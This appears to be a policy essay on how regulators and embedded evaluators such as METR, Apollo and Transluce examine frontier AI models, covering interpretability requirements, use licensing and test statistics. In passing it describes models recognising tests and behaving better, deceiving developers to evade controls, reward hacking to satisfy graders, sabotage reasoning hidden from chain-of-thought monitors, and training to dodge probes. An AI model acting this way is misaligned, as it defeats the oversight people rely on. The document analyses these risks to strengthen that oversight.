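METR reviewed the same section, but with less information than Claude had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who have only the report can find a gap in its argument but not an incident that the company left out.

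### Why OpenAI's decision did not need interpretability

News reports in September 2026 said that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment tests. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 despite some reckless behaviour. The companies used different tests on different models, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved worse, so the two decisions don't show that OpenAI was stricter.

The decision does show that a developer can have sufficient reason to hold back a model without understanding it. Repeated deception in realistic tests justifies delaying a release, whatever the cause. A good result is more ambiguous, because the model may be safe or may have recognised the test. Interpretability is therefore more useful for checking a model that has passed its tests than for confirming a failure.

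Interpretability can also help a developer repair a model that has failed. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's staff scrambled in the summer of 2026 to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability company that Anthropic has backed. The possible acquisition price of more than $5 billion suggests that OpenAI expected the technology to do more than provide material for a system card, though a buyer may also be paying for a company's staff or future products.

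### METR at Anthropic

Outside experts used to see little more than a finished model or a company's report about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this access comes too late, because a model can do damage while the developer is using it internally, long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers cannot learn this from the model alone. Apollo says that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents arose much earlier in development, and that tests on the final version could not have caught it.

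In October 2026 Anthropic responded to similar concerns by giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants evaluators to see that information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. They must have the necessary expertise and hold no shares in the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

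This goes well beyond METR's earlier work for Anthropic. For its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and some other material. It reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised one received on 3 March, so Anthropic could correct the argument before updating the public version. A team inside the company can also look for evidence that the company did not think to include.

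Readers of the first results still have to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, a question more about the company than about any model's internals. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

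METR was allowed to disclose that it had based these conclusions partly on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert can't check whether METR chose the right one. Under this arrangement, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is competent and independent, but it doesn't produce evidence that an opposing party could test in court.

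### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research has disclosed the most about staffing. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years in total. They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question bears most directly on opacity, because if a model can plan sabotage without leaving a trace in its chain of thought, a monitor that reads nothing else will miss it.

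Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI gives it reason to examine training as well as the finished model. Apollo found that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. It also found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user or OpenAI's leadership asked for. If the grader tests for good behaviour, a model trained this way may score well because it is aiming to satisfy the grader.

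METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the terms. METR can question saved versions of the model, read records of its training and tests, and set its own priorities within the agreed run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

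Transluce, the lab that studied why a Llama model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, will assess OpenAI's alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They will check how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. This comes close to measuring d for OpenAI's tests. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs. Transluce expects to make a fuller assessment in early 2027.

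Only Goodfire's assignment is chiefly about interpretability. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to analyze the internals of OpenAI's models and help monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. A regulator should not count advice to the developer as an independent audit, and OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire is another reason for caution.

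### What the assessors may see and publish

In September, before these agreements, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx says.

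OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo's assessors may talk to employees on an approved list and can ask to speak to others. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A company has legitimate reasons to control who discusses its secrets, but an employee who notices a problem might not report it if the employer must hear about it first.

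Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI of anything it learns from talking to employees, unless Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

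The terms for Transluce include a larger restriction, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise from internal use. Transluce does have editorial control of its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions.

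Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. The most useful precedent for a regulator may be that OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine its training records, unreleased models and internal tests. OpenAI would now struggle to argue that such access cannot be provided safely, though it could still object to the cost or to giving a less trusted assessor the same access.

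## How much understanding a regulator could require before release

No published American rule requires a developer to understand a model's internals before releasing it. A regulator could already require developers to report their interpretability work, give qualified outsiders access to the model, and search for specific dangers with tools of known accuracy. It could not sensibly demand proof that a model will never do something dangerous, because nobody can supply that proof for a large model.

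### What American rules require now

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can meet all these duties using only behavioural tests.

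One provision comes closer to a model's internals. If a model deceives its developer to get round controls, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report the deception within 15 days of discovering it, unless it occurred in a test designed to provoke it. A developer that never looks inside its models may discover less deception and so have less to report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with language from California's law, and the amendment contains nearly the same duties as that law (New York State Senate, 2026). The amendment also creates a state office that can add reporting requirements, so the office could probably make developers report their interpretability work without a new law. A bill introduced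 in May would have the office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026).

The federal rules are narrower as written. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order does not mention model internals or authorise mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress calls the programme voluntary "in name only" because the administration had used export controls against Anthropic.

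The government has kept the White House AI framework private. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Until the government does, outsiders cannot check whether the framework covers models' internals.

Six companies also signed a White House accord in September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a plan for independent audits and "robust internal controls". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they have since agreed to. By 31 December, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January. The commitments are voluntary, set no date for the auditors to finish,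 and do not mention model internals. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI show that a company could still let its auditor study them.

### Five possible requirements

A regulator that wanted more understanding could choose among at least five requirements. The table shows the estimated labour cost of each for one frontier model, at $100 an hour and excluding computing costs.

| Requirement | Hours | Cost | Can developers meet it now? |
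|---|---|---|---|
| Report what interpretability work they did | 160 | $16,000 | Yes |
| Let qualified outsiders study the internals | 4,000 | $400,000 | Yes, but few outsiders are qualified |
| Search for ten named dangers with tools of measured accuracy | 1,700 | $170,000 | For some dangers |
| Try to explain 100 outputs the regulator chooses | 300 | $30,000 | For about 25 of the 100 |
| Show that a class of behaviour is absent | Unknown | Unknown | No |

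The figure for access comes from Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, and the figure for explanations comes from the success rate and hours Anthropic reported in 2025. The other two are guesses based on the assumptions that two people work on the report for two weeks and that searching for each danger takes one person-month.

A useful report would state which version of the model the researchers examined, which methods they used, which parts they covered and what they failed to explain. The regulator could not verify much of this from the document, but an assessor inside the company could compare the report with internal records. California and New York already prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could still comply by doing almost no research and reporting that. The requirement would mainly let customers, investors and regulators see which developers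 had done the research.

Giving outsiders access takes more time. Six people can put in only about 1,000 hours during the 30-day federal window, a quarter of the work in Apollo's pilot. A regulator that wanted a similar study would have to start it while the developer was still training the model. It would also have to find qualified assessors. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* notes that these methods demand a deep understanding of model internals and familiarity with specialised software. A developer might choose friendly assessors or show them a different version from the one it releases. To prevent this, the regulator can appoint the assessors itself, record a digital fingerprint of the weights they examine, and require the released model to match it.

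A regulator could list dangerous behaviours, such as deceiving operators or hiding abilities during tests, and require a search for them. To test the search method, an independent laboratory plants the behaviours in some copies of a model, leaves other copies clean, and measures how well the method distinguishes the two groups. If the method finds 45 of 50 planted faults, its measured detection rate is 90%, and the true rate for faults of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%. The clean copies show how often it raises false alarms. The laboratory would have to keep its test copies secret, because a developer that trained a model against a known probe might teach the model to avoid the probe while keeping the behaviour.

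This is probably the most useful of the five requirements because a regulator can compare the measured rate across developers and raise the required rate as tools improve, even if planted faults are easier to find than accidental ones.

Explanations are harder to use as a condition of release. If developers chose which outputs to explain, they would choose easy ones, so the regulator should draw the outputs at random and count the failures. A second team should also repeat a sample of the explanations, since competent analysts can find different mechanisms for the same behaviour. A rule that required all 100 explanations would block every large model. After a serious incident in testing, when people want to know why the model acted as it did, a regulator could reasonably require the developer to try to explain it and publish the result.

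Requiring developers to prove that a model lacks a class of behaviour would either amount to a ban or encourage them to define the class so narrowly that the claim meant little. A regulator can instead require developers to show that they have limited the harm from undiscovered faults, for instance by restricting what the model can access.

### Licensing the use

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue against making the use of AI depend decisively on understanding its internals. They accept that such evidence is valuable, but they want authorities to approve particular uses, such as sorting patients' messages at a hospital, based on checks of those uses.

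Models' abilities are uneven. In one field experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. Approval for one task is therefore little evidence that a model can do a similar one, however well anyone understands the model.

Konrad and colleagues set six conditions:

- the approval covers a defined purpose, and real use stays within it
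- somebody can check the outputs
- somebody watches for failures after release
- a named party is responsible
- affected people can get reasons and appeal
- the authority has decided in advance what would make it withdraw approval

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and properly documented, and 0 otherwise. The lowest score decides:

Score = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A hospital that met every condition except monitoring would average 0.83 but score 0, so it could not use the system. Many existing products might fail the monitoring condition. A review cited by Konrad and colleagues found that only 62 of 692 documents (9.0%) on AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a prospective study of the device after release.

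The lowest-score rule stops a company from using good test results to make up for having no appeals process. But a score of 1 does not show how good the monitoring is. The six conditions also work best when harm comes in single cases that people can notice and correct. A patient can appeal a bad decision, but no appeal would help after a model had assisted a biological attack or escaped from its developer's computers, which could happen before any hospital had applied to use it.

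Konrad and colleagues concede part of this. They agree that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and they call such evidence necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. This is a large concession, because hidden objectives are among the main reasons to regulate frontier models before release. Their proposal is convincing as a rule for hospitals, lenders and employers, but it does not replace a rule for developers.

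### What the 53-point gap measures

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%) in its answers, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%. Konrad and colleagues cite this gap of 53 percentage points to show that understanding a model does not bring control over it.

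The researchers then tried to make the model act on what the probe had found. They tested three methods on Qwen and one on a second model, Steerling-8B, which its makers designed to operate using labelled medical concepts.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing labelled concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Strengthening sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
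| Activation patching, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shifting activations towards those of correct answers, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. In Steerling-8B, changing concepts at random worked about as well as changing the relevant ones.

However, the 53-point gap compares two different quantities, so it does not measure this failure. The probe's 98.2% is the chance that it ranks a random hazard above a random harmless case, while the model's 45.1% is the share of hazards it flagged. A fair comparison would hold both to the same false-alarm rate. The software that read the model's answers also missed some warnings. Basu and colleagues report that a refined version of the software raised the model's rate to 72.9%, which would reduce the gap to about 25 points.

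The choice of cases probably raised the probe's score too. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that learned only to tell the physician's cases from the real messages would have scored about 83%.

The failed corrections are better evidence than the gap, although they come from two small models and an autoencoder trained on only 62,662 tokens. But a hospital could use the probe as an alarm without repairing the model internally, and send flagged messages to a nurse, much as Basu and colleagues suggest. The study therefore supports requiring probes whose accuracy has been measured, and gives a regulator good reason to doubt a developer that promises to correct errors by adjusting activations.

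### Surgeons and drugs

Konrad and colleagues point out that nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's cognition to let her operate. Hospitals and licensing boards rely on her training, examinations, supervised practice and results, and can withdraw permission if she does badly. On this view, requiring an explanation of an AI model's mechanism applies a different standard from the one people face, rather than a stricter version of it.

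The comparison with surgeons is a good answer to anyone who thinks opacity alone should rule out a use, but it is a weaker guide to how much testing is enough. Examiners know from long experience which human skills go together, so they can assume that a competent surgeon can count, but language models that handle difficult questions have failed to count the letters in a word. A faulty model can also make the same mistake on the same day in every hospital that uses it, whereas a bad surgeon harms one patient at a time.

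The surgeon also has a career to lose, which gives her a reason to behave as well after the examination as during it. A model has no licence or savings, so penalties can influence it only through its developer or the hospital. Licensing boards have never been able to read a surgeon's neurons, but developers can record every activation in their models. The fact that society manages without such evidence for surgeons is therefore a poor reason to ignore it for AI.

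Drugs are the other common comparison, and regulators approve them for a stated use based on trials. For decades, doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder and paracetamol for pain without a settled account of how either works.

Unlike a drug, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and its developer can change it overnight with an update. Drug regulators know what a drug contains and see toxicology results before large human trials begin. They can also order a recall, whereas a model cannot be recalled once people have downloaded its weights. Trials of a few thousand patients still miss rare side effects, so regulators continue to collect reports after approval. The drug comparison therefore supports releasing a model without a full explanation of how it works only where the developer can keep monitoring the model and withdraw it.

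### What a clean test record can show

AI tests miss rare failures for the same reason. As in the insulin example, a model that fails with probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

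p ≈ 3 / n

After n tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a developer needs to run 3 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same claim.

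Running the tests would cost about $30,000, but having experts judge the answers would cost $25 million. At five minutes an answer, they would need 250,000 hours, or 125 person-years. An AI grader would be far cheaper, but its mistakes would weaken the result. If it missed half of all failures, the highest plausible failure rate would double to 6/n.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. In one experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, compared with 0.92 for people (0.5 is chance). Barez and colleagues add that a model may have seen the test questions in training, or may pass by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere. If the model is updated after release, the test results are from an earlier version.

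Examining a model's internals can show that it behaves better because it recognises a test, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But no such method yet gives a limit on the failure rate comparable to the 3/n limit from n tests without a failure. A regulator should therefore ask for tests to estimate how often ordinary failures occur, and for examination of the model's internals to find reasons to distrust those tests.

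### Amodei's case for interpretability

Dario Amodei argued for much deeper understanding in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A deceptive model may be hard to catch in the act, so behavioural evidence could leave developers arguing about a danger they can neither confirm nor rule out. Amodei wanted something like a brain scan for models, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. He warned that extremely powerful models might arrive before the scan was ready.

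Even so, Amodei opposed making interpretability compulsory then, because it was unclear what a law should require. He proposed that developers disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, the least demanding requirement in the table above. That was a sensible limit in early 2025. Since then, researchers have tested automated investigators on deliberately misaligned models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside assessors access. A law could now also require such access and measured searches, though Amodei's objection still applies to requiring complete explanations.

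Regulators have another reason to begin with requirements that produce measurements. According to Barez and colleagues, many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but hardly anyone has tested this. If regulators record what each search finds and what the developer changes as a result, they can drop the searches that never affect a decision.

### Who can afford the rules

The four feasible requirements would take about $616,000 of labour per model. That is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 12% for one that earns $5 million. If every developer had to pay it, the rules would favour large firms. California avoids this with a revenue threshold. Its legislature said it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

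Regulators can also share the cost. New York will charge large developers to fund its new office's operations. If it spent some of that money on a laboratory with models containing planted faults, smaller developers could use the same tests without building their own.

Secret rules can also favour large firms. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that developers of open-weight models are unsure whether they can submit their models for federal testing. Some fear that customers will turn to closed models that appear to have government approval. Publishing the criteria would address much of this concern at almost no cost.

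Licensing by use would put the main duties on whoever deploys a model, which could be a small clinic renting a proprietary one. The clinic can track its patients' outcomes and hear their complaints, but it cannot search for a hidden trigger in weights it has never seen. It would also be wasteful for thousands of clinics to try, so the developer should do that search once, before release.
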